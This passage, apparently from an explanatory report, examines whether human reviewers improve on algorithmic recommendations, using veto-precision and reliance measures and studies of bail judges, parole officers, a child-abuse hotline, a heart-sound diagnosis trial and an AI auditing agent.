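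In the worked example, the worse reviewer passes the first test and the better one fails it. The system is right 90% of the time. The reviewer who ends with 860 correct decisions accepts 86% of its recommendations, so she passes. The reviewer who ends with 932 accepts 93.2% and fails. Both easily pass the second test, although each misses half of the errors. The third test requires knowing what each reviewer would have decided alone.

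Accuracy alone can also hide what a change to the software has done. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two interventions may look equally effective even though one makes people override more and the other makes them override less. Take the reviewer with 860 right decisions. If a new screen design leads her to approve everything, her total rises to 900. If a different design raises her catch rate to 90% and leaves her false-veto rate at 10%, she makes 90 right vetoes and 90 wrong ones, which also brings her total to 900. She is redundant under the first design but much better at finding errors under the second. Adding a third design that cut her false vetoes would raise the total further under the second design but not under the first, where she vetoes nothing.

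### Raising precision by vetoing only obvious errors

A reviewer whose employer rewards precision can raise hers by vetoing less. Suppose five of the 100 wrong recommendations are obvious errors, such as a loan refusal based on an income with a missing zero. If she vetoes those five and approves everything else, her precision is 100%. But her catch rate is only 5%, and 905 decisions are right, compared with 932 when her precision was 74%.

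Vetoing less is sometimes an improvement, though. Suppose the better reviewer was confident about 40 of her 68 vetoes, of which 38 were right, and doubtful about the other 28, of which 12 were right. Dropping the doubtful vetoes would have raised her precision from 74% to 95% and the number of right decisions from 932 to 936. Her average precision was well above break-even, but her doubtful vetoes had a precision of 43%, which is below break-even at equal stakes. If the log records how confident the reviewer was, an organisation can apply the break-even test to each group separately.

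Fewer vetoes also make precision harder to estimate. If 10 of a reviewer's 14 vetoes were right, her measured precision is 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 88%. The lender in the loan example could not tell from this whether the precision of her vetoes of refusals reaches 85%.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Veto precision describes the final decision but doesn't measure whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. To measure that, researchers ask people to decide once alone and again after seeing the recommendation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures appropriate reliance with two rates. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the rate at which people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the rate at which people kept their answer when they were right at first and the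 AI was wrong. The ideal value of both is 1.

Here is an invented set of 1,000 cases, again with 100 wrong recommendations:

| Reviewer's first decision | AI | Cases | What she finally does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 750 | Keeps her decision |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | Switches in 120, holds firm in 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | Holds firm in 45, switches in 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Keeps her decision |

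Her RAIR is 120/150, or 80%, and her RSR is 45/60, or 75%. She also passes the third test of excessive reliance, because she accepts 25% of the wrong suggestions in the third row and 80% of the right ones in the second. Her final decision differs from the AI's in 75 cases and is correct in 45 of them, so her veto precision is 60%. Alone, she would have made 810 right decisions and the AI 900, while together they make 915.

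The two rates use only 210 of the 1,000 cases. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be inferred when the first decision already matches the advice. Outside the laboratory, a bigger obstacle is that most organisations never record a first decision. Schoeffer and colleagues add that asking for one can change the behaviour under study, because people may anchor on an answer they have committed to. Veto precision needs only the log and a later check of who was right.

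*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task and divides their losses into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to tell in which cases to follow it. Telling reviewers to override less might reduce the first kind of loss, but it would do little for a reviewer who overrides at a sensible rate and chooses the wrong cases.

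Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, object that RAIR and RSR are calculated from small subsets of cases, which tends to make the estimates less certain. They propose a single score for *appropriate reliance*, calculated over all cases. It counts a case as a success if the person

- followed right advice after being wrong;
- rejected wrong advice, whether or not they were right at first;
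- shared a right answer with the AI and became more confident;
- shared a wrong answer with the AI and became less confident.

A second score, *appropriate influence*, corrects the first for luck:

$$\text{appropriate influence} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{appropriate reliance}}{1 - \text{appropriate reliance expected by chance}}$$

It is 1 for perfect reliance, 0 for reliance no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

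Campagner and colleagues applied the scores to four studies in which clinicians made about 15,000 diagnostic decisions with simulated AI systems. Overall, the final decisions agreed with the AI 79% of the time, but appropriate reliance was only 51%, and appropriate influence was −0.05. The worst result came from 12 radiologists reading knee scans, who agreed with the AI 71% of the time and had an appropriate influence of −0.59. They changed their minds in only 6% of cases, so most of the agreement existed before the AI gave any advice, and they often rejected advice that would have corrected them.

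The negative scores need cautious reading. A radiologist who is right, receives correct advice and remains just as confident doesn't count as a success, even if she was already certain and could not have responded better. In the study of spinal X-rays, appropriate influence was −0.22, yet the odds of a correct decision were twice as high with the AI as without it. That study was small, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images, but it shows that the score can be negative even when decisions improve.

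### A small real data set with a machine as reviewer

Published studies seldom report enough to fill in the whole two-by-two table. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does, but its reviewer is an AI agent, not a human. It describes a four-agent AI system that looks for security vulnerabilities in software. One agent, the Verifier, judges whether a piece of code is vulnerable or safe. Another, the Audit Agent, can overturn the verdict if it finds a specific flaw in the reasoning. Both run on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The results don't measure how well people veto, but they provide real decisions with known answers on which to try the formulas.

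The test set contained 870 functions (short units of code), half of them vulnerable and half the repaired versions of the same code. In the main configuration, the Audit Agent vetoed 186 verdicts, nearly all of them changes from "vulnerable" to "safe". The rest of the table can be worked out from the detection rates that Fang and colleagues report with and without auditing:

| | Vetoed | Upheld | Total |
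|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier wrong | 105 | 295 | 400 |
| Verifier right | 81 | 389 | 470 |
| Total | 186 | 684 | 870 |

Veto precision was 56.5%, the catch rate 26% and the false-veto rate 17%. Correct verdicts rose from 470 to 494, raising accuracy from 54% to 57%.

Fang and colleagues compare the precision with a random baseline of 50%. The fairer baseline is the Verifier's error rate of 46%, so the Audit Agent beat chance by somewhat more than they claim. Each correct veto removed a false alarm, and each wrong one hid a real vulnerability. At a precision of 56.5%, the vetoes do more good than harm only if a hidden vulnerability is less than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Many security teams would put that ratio much higher. If it were ten, the break-even precision would be 91%.

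The figure also depends on the test set's artificial mix of vulnerable and safe code. In the full collection the test set came from, about 3% of functions are vulnerable. If the agents kept the same rates there, veto precision on "vulnerable" verdicts would be about 98%. Vetoing those verdicts at random would already be right about 97% of the time, because nearly all of them would be false alarms.

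Many of the wrong vetoes concerned code that is dangerous because a safety check is missing, such as a check on the size of a memory buffer. The Verifier correctly inferred the danger from the missing check, but the Audit Agent tended to reject this as speculation. A single precision figure does not show this pattern, which the developers could address by changing the Audit Agent's instructions.

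Fang and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the system judged both the vulnerable function and its repaired version correctly. In the main configuration, auditing raised this number from 94 to 122. In another configuration, where the agents examined only the most suspicious spot in each function, 80 of 140 vetoes were correct, a precision of 57.1%, which was slightly higher than in the main configuration. These vetoes raised the number of correct verdicts on individual functions by 20, but the number of correct pairs fell by one.

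## Do judges improve on bail algorithms when they override them?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a recommendation and a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. The judge can override the recommendation. A *harsh override* detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, and a *lenient override* releases someone it recommended detaining.

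Bail courts are good places to study overrides because they handle thousands of similar cases, and some assign judges almost at random. They are also a clear case of selective labels, because the court learns whether a defendant returns for trial and stays out of trouble only if the judge releases him. When a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can observe whether the override was wrong.

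### What court records leave out

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and the judge detains 20 of them (the figures are invented). Of the 80 she releases, 8 get into trouble, which is 10%. Her overrides could still be good or bad:

| | Detained defendants who would have got into trouble | Harsh overrides that were right | Misconduct rate if all 100 had gone free |
|---|---|---|---|
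| Skilled judge | 10 of 20 | 50% | 18% |
| Unskilled judge | 1 of 20 | 5% | 9% |

The court's records are identical in both rows. If a researcher assumed that the 10% misconduct rate among released defendants would have been the same had the algorithm released everyone, they would miss the skilled judge's contribution. They would also miss that the unskilled judge jailed 20 people and ended up with a riskier group of released defendants than if she had jailed no one.

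Comparing judges with each other doesn't solve the problem, because a judge can reduce misconduct just by detaining more people. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants:

| | Released | Got into trouble | Misconduct rate | Algorithm's rate if it released the same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 9 | 10% | 12% |
| Judge B | 75 | 6 | 8% | 4% |

Judge B has the lower misconduct rate, but she is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release, while Judge A is better than it. Researchers need the figures in the last column to make this comparison, but no court can look them up, because the algorithm would have released some of the people the judges detained.

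### Recovering the missing outcomes

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that column for 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city had developed its own simple points system. It gave points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and turned them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity. The top score for new criminal activity always produced a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16% of cases.

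The judges saw the scores, the recommendation and a report with details the tool did not use, such as a fuller description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. They generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. So the researchers could see most of what the judges knew, which is unusual in studies of overrides.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Because the tool recommended release much more often than detention, slightly more than half of the overrides were harsh, meaning the judge rejected a recommendation to release, and the outcome is missing in those cases.

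The method relies on how the court assigned cases. It sat around the clock, and about 60 judges took turns on duty. Which judge a defendant got depended on when he was arrested, so among people arrested at the same time and place it was close to random. Each judge should therefore have seen about the same mix of defendants, once the researchers adjusted for shifts. They then proceeded as follows:

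1. Take every defendant with a risk score below some cutoff, and compare judges who released different shares of that group. Suppose that one judge released 80% of them and had a misconduct rate of 10%, while another released 90% and had a rate of 11%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 12%. This estimates what would happen if the whole group went free, which is exactly what an algorithm with that cutoff would do.
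2. Repeat this for many cutoffs, from one that releases just under 70% of all defendants to one that releases everybody. The results trace out the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.
4. Estimate what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm, after allowing for the fact that a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

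In symbols, the third step calculates

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the algorithm's rate when its cutoff $s(j)$ releases the same share. A judge who overrides only because she is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, but who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means that she was worse than the tool at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

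The first step is the most open to doubt because it extends a line beyond what some judges did. The extension is usually short, since many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious version, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then allowed for the best and worst cases among the remaining defendants. The results changed very little.

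### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the final article, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, includes the same 90% and 10% figures and the finding that most judges did no better than random.

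The judges released about as many defendants as the algorithm would have, which makes the effect of their overrides easy to see. Following every recommendation would have freed 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. The judges freed 83%, with a misconduct rate of 15.9%. For every 100 defendants who came before the court, about 13 were released and committed misconduct under the judges, compared with about 12 under the algorithm, which would also have jailed slightly fewer people.

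By the study's estimate, the judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to release. Releasing everyone would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the defendants the judges actually released. For that to be true, the detained defendants must have been safer on average than the released ones. The figures imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

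However, the evidence for that implication is weak. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the judges as a group may have been about as good as chance rather than worse. The 95% confidence interval for the share of judges who did worse than chance is also wide, from roughly 40% to nearly 100%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger, since the standard error on the 90% is about six points.

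Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have released everyone and still had a lower misconduct rate among those released. But the number of people who engaged in misconduct would have risen from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because so many more would have been free.

The overrides would have looked much better if judged only by the outcomes the court observed. Defendants released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to get into trouble than those released in line with a recommendation, which puts their misconduct rate at about 29%. Counting the other 71% as correct overrides would give a veto precision of 71%, even though most of the judges chose no better than at random. Random releases would also have scored well, because most defendants with high risk scores don't get into trouble.

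Luck did not fully explain the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict the judge's misconduct rate in the later one. A judge predicted to be one point above the algorithm's rate was on average 0.69 points above it. A court could therefore learn something about its judges from their records, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too noisy to identify the good ones.

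The researchers also built a machine-learning model from the same inputs as the points system. It reduced misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

### What the better judges did differently

To study what separated good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group includes some judges who were probably slightly worse than the algorithm, but it still lowered misconduct by 1.5 points on average, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

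The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, so a court could not have identified its weak judges by looking for high override rates. Skill was not significantly linked to experience, gender, political affiliation or having a law degree. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with only 62 judges that estimate is quite uncertain.

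The two groups also used the tool's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs alone. The predicted decisions for the two groups performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' were worse, so the difference between the groups came from something outside the tool's inputs. This supports the usual argument for human review, that reviewers have private information, but only for a minority of the judges. Private information seems to have led the rest to make mistakes.

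The low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or who lived out of state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against adults or for whom court staff had noted aggravating factors, both of which predicted misconduct.

Some judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. Low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the four shifts after they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person. High-skill judges' release rates barely changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate among released defendants, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

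The two groups also attached different conditions to release. Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. High-skill judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones more often said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail.

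If conditions such as treatment or supervision prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage over the algorithm may come from the conditions they set rather than from their choice of whom to release. The study can't separate the two because it treats every decision as either release or detention. The distinction matters because a court could set better conditions and still follow the algorithm's choice of whom to release.

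### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

Judges may, however, have good reasons to accept a little more misconduct. A judge might care mainly about violence and not much about missed court dates, or she might release a defendant because he is the only person looking after his children. The algorithm would then do better than her at reducing total misconduct, which wasn't her goal.

The objection has less force in this city than it would elsewhere, because the law let bail judges consider only facts that bore on a defendant's risk of misconduct, and they had explicit instructions not to pursue other goals. The same approach would not work for sentencing, where judges may legitimately weigh several aims.

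Judges don't always follow instructions, so Angelova and colleagues checked their finding in several ways. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. In separate analyses by the defendant's age, race and education and by the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% did worse. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so a concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the less accurate judges' poor results.

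These tests are good evidence against the idea that judges simply cared about more serious crimes. They are weaker evidence against the idea that judges showed mercy for reasons the data don't record, such as a sick parent or a job the defendant would lose. But mercy doesn't explain the specific mistakes, such as detaining more people because a stranger had committed a crime, or holding it against a defendant that he has no telephone.

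Judges may also want to protect themselves. A judge may face criticism if someone she released commits a murder, but nobody will ever prove that a detention was unnecessary. Albright (2025) found that recommendations to be lenient made bail judges more lenient, in a pattern consistent with recommendations shielding them from blame.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on nine factors covering their age and criminal history. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant leave without depositing any money.

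The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call the results an illustration of their method and not the trial's final findings. These are the decisions, using the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 344 | 335 |
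| – judge gave a signature bond instead | 195 (57%) | 162 (48%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 599 | 613 |
| – judge imposed cash bail instead | 89 (15%) | 70 (11%) |
| Cash bail imposed overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The percentages in the last column are close to those in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges overrode 54% of the harsh recommendations and 12% of the lenient ones. The middle column shows how often the judge would disagree with the PSA without seeing its recommendation. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points but left the share of defendants who got cash bail almost unchanged, because the judge moved towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others.

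Selective labels are a problem here too. If a defendant gets cash bail, nobody knows whether he would have committed a crime on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around this for one comparison, because both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have the same number of such people, and the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of them in one group and 610 in the other. The second group then has 10 fewer cases of unnecessary cash bail, though nobody knows the total in either group.

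Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. It did not detectably change the overall error rate, the share of unnecessary cash bail decisions, or the share of defendants who got a signature bond and were then arrested again.

The researchers also examined whether the judge's overrides were correct. When the PSA recommends cash bail, a correct override gives a signature bond to somebody who would not commit a new crime. The judge would have made some of those decisions anyway, so the researchers compared how often they occurred with and without the recommendation. They again found no clear improvement and concluded that the judge did not necessarily override the PSA correctly. This comparison measures what the recommendation added. It does not give the veto precision of the judge's overrides, which would require knowing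 what the people who got cash bail would have done.

### Why the PSA did worse alone

The PSA never set bail on its own in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for how it would have performed. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases.

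Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, and it would not have been clearly better or worse at avoiding new crimes. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Because only about a quarter of the cases in the data involved a new crime, a rule that imposes cash bail on many more people will mostly affect people who would not have committed one. When the researchers gave the same information to Llama 3, an open-source language model, its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's and would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

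Whether the judge did better than the PSA overall depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared them under different assumptions, treating an unnecessary cash bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. The data clearly favoured the judge at ratios of 1.78 or higher. Below that, they didn't clearly favour either. Many officials would consider the new crime worse, and for them the trial doesn't settle whether the judge or the PSA should decide.

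Whether a decision counts as an error depends only on what the defendant would do on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would have reoffended on a signature bond therefore counts as correct, even if he pays it, is released and reoffends.

### Why both studies can be right

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge they studied was better than the algorithm at avoiding unnecessary harshness. These findings are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff until it released as many people as each judge did, which tested who ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations with their existing cutoff.

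An invented example shows how a judge can win one comparison and lose the other. Of 100 defendants, 25 would commit a new crime if released without cash bail:

| | Cash bail imposed | Unnecessary cash bail | New crimes missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's recommendations | 36 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Algorithm, limited to the 25 highest scores | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

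The judge makes slightly fewer errors than the algorithm, and far fewer of the harsh kind. But if the court raised the algorithm's cutoff so that it recommended cash bail for only 25 people, the algorithm would make fewer errors of both kinds than she does. Her advantage came mostly from choosing a better number of people for cash bail, rather than from judging individual defendants well, and a court can make that choice once for everybody by changing the formula.

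The result in the example also depends on how the two errors are weighted. If a missed crime is twice as bad as unnecessary cash bail, the weighted error total is 44 for the original recommendations and 48 for the judge, so she loses her small advantage. If unnecessary cash bail is twice as bad as a missed crime, the recommendations total 55 and the judge 48, so she does better.

No one has shown that the Wisconsin judge was in this position. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare her with the PSA at an equal rate of cash bail, and she may have ranked defendants better than it did. The two places also used different tools, and the mid-Atlantic city had adapted its tool to local defendants. The Wisconsin dataset is about a twentieth of the size, so effects that would be clear among the mid-Atlantic city's 37,855 cases could easily go undetected there. Setting cash bail also differs from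 detaining someone, because some defendants pay and are released.

Angelova and colleagues' comparison is usually more useful to a court considering limits on overrides, because the court can change the cutoff. Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one if the court would have to follow the recommendations as they are. The Wisconsin results are a good reason to check that the cutoff fits how the court weighs the two errors before agreeing to follow them.

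### Overrides in parole supervision

Parole officers make a similar decision when they determine how closely to supervise someone after prison. Missing outcomes are less of a problem here because nearly everyone on parole is free to reoffend, so the records show what happened after both harsh and lenient overrides. But they don't show how the same person would have behaved under a different level of supervision.

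*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm gave each person a score from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialised supervision. The study focused on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter for 941.

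Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the people for whom officers followed the recommendation, 55% of those with a harsh override and 63% of those with a lenient one. After adjusting for differences in background, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that harsh overrides cut reoffending by 5 to 8 percentage points and that lenient ones had no significant effect. They take this as evidence that officers know things the algorithm doesn't, and that they can safely relax supervision in some cases. (Powell works for the state agency that supervises the parolees.)

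The evidence for this is weak, because officers did not choose whom to override at random. Assamidanov and Powell acknowledge this but argue that it makes their estimate conservative, since officers would pick people they thought were especially dangerous. Their data are mixed on this point. People who got harsh overrides had more arrests for violence, but they were also older and had fewer felony, property and drug arrests, which may have made them less likely to reoffend even without an override. The estimated effect shrank from 8 points to 5 as the researchers accounted for more of these differences, and it might shrink further if they could measure the rest. They also report that Georgia assigned officers to parolees at random, but this doesn't help much, because the analysis compares people who got overrides with people who didn't and ignores which officer each person had.

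Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the officers chose well, because close supervision might reduce reoffending for anybody near the boundary. In that case, choosing people at random would have had the same result. To show that the officers' judgement added something, the researchers would have to find that stricter supervision helped the people the officers chose more than it would have helped others with the same score.

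*Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of people under federal supervision in the United States, found instead that overrides made the federal risk tool's predictions less accurate. Nearly all the overrides moved people into a higher risk category, especially people convicted of sex offences. This is evidence against the officers' ability to predict, but some correct overrides may look like mistakes. If an officer correctly judges that someone is dangerous and closer supervision then keeps him from reoffending, the tool's original, lower rating will seem more accurate.

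## Can reviewers tell which recommendations are wrong?

A reviewer is useful only if she overrides wrong recommendations more readily than right ones. Selective labels make this hard to check from court records. Researchers can avoid that problem by studying known errors, either ones caused by a software fault or ones they planted themselves.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The strongest field evidence that reviewers can tell which recommendations are wrong comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. It uses welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records to estimate how likely it is that the authorities will remove a child from the home or that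 someone will report the child again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong. Database queries had been returning zeros in place of the recorded values, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The fault created a rare natural experiment, because researchers could not ethically have shown workers false scores for real children. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

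| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Cases that had the label only because the score was wrong | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | around 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of the mandatory labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They overrode 43% of the wrong labels, which is their catch rate for this kind of error. Wrong labels were therefore about 1.3 times as common among overridden cases as among all labelled cases (43/34), which is slightly better than chance. The reviewer in the earlier worked example had a ratio of 3.6 and still did net harm.

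The workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. What the investigators found suggests that the workers were right to worry. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. (Selective labels still hide the answer for the cases the workers turned down.)

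De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' access to other information was a key reason for these results. The workers knew what the caller had said, which was information the tool didn't have. They could also look up the family in the county's data system, which still held the correct history, and they had done the job without a score before 2016. The tool displayed only a number, without an explanation or its inputs. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records.

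The workers could correct a score without noticing that it was wrong. A worker who read the file, formed a view and gave the score some weight would tend to end up closer to the correct score than to the displayed one, because her view and the correct score rested on the same records. The workers did give the scores some weight. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that merited the mandatory label, up from 58%.

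So the hotline is better evidence that people can correct errors using independent information than that they can detect a malfunction. The errors were also relatively easy to correct, because the tool's inputs were wrong and the workers could see the right ones. If a tool has the right inputs and still makes a bad prediction, looking up the records may not help.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

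Reviewers do worse when they have nothing else to consult. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

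The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They had actually set its recommendations by hand, making them correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each heart sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

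Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened to the recording and classified it on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the second group to catch more errors because they had to think for themselves first.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every recommendation was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, and participants would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the other three blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the judge-first group's unaided answers, because the AI's recommendations led people away from correct answers.

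There was no sign that judging first helped, as expected. In the last block, the people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points.

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed a change. In the judge-first group, people's unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in their unaided answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

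A doctor may give the same wrong answer as an AI without having been misled by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same one in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and physicians never saw its output, they still made the same error as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Physicians and AI systems seem to find some of the same cases hard, and reviewers are unlikely to catch errors they would have made themselves.

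### Why disagreement is a poor guide

A natural rule for a reviewer is to veto whatever she disagrees with. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own, her errors are unrelated to the AI's, and each of 1,000 cases has two options (the figures are invented):

| AI accuracy | Right vetoes | Wrong vetoes | Veto precision | Right decisions without and with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 900 → 800 |
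| 60% | 320 | 120 | 73% | 600 → 800 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 500 → 800 |
| 0% | 800 | 0 | 100% | 0 → 800 |

Her catch rate is 80% in every row, and she always ends up with 800 right decisions, because vetoing every disagreement amounts to deciding alone. With the best AI, she loses 100 right decisions this way, so she should veto only when she is unusually sure. With the worst ones, she should trust her own answer. To tell which situation she is in, she has to know how reliable the AI currently is or, failing that, have a good sense of which of her own judgements to trust. Most people in the heart-sound trial had neither. They didn't notice the AI's decline, and they became less confident even though their accuracy didn't fall.

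The largest pooled analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar pattern across 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse in tasks that involved making decisions.

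That comparison is demanding, because a doctor with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than she would have done without it. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they tested systems older than today's language models. More accurate systems would put more reviewers in the top row of the table, where overriding a recommendation just because they disagree with it does harm, unless the reviewers have information the system lacks.

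More recent reviews don't necessarily update that average. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 10 of its 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, while others described clinicians who trusted the AI too little. A count like this shows that both problems occur, but it doesn't measure their net effect.

### Feedback that physicians did not use

If reviewers can't tell that a system is failing, an obvious remedy is to show them how their cases turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

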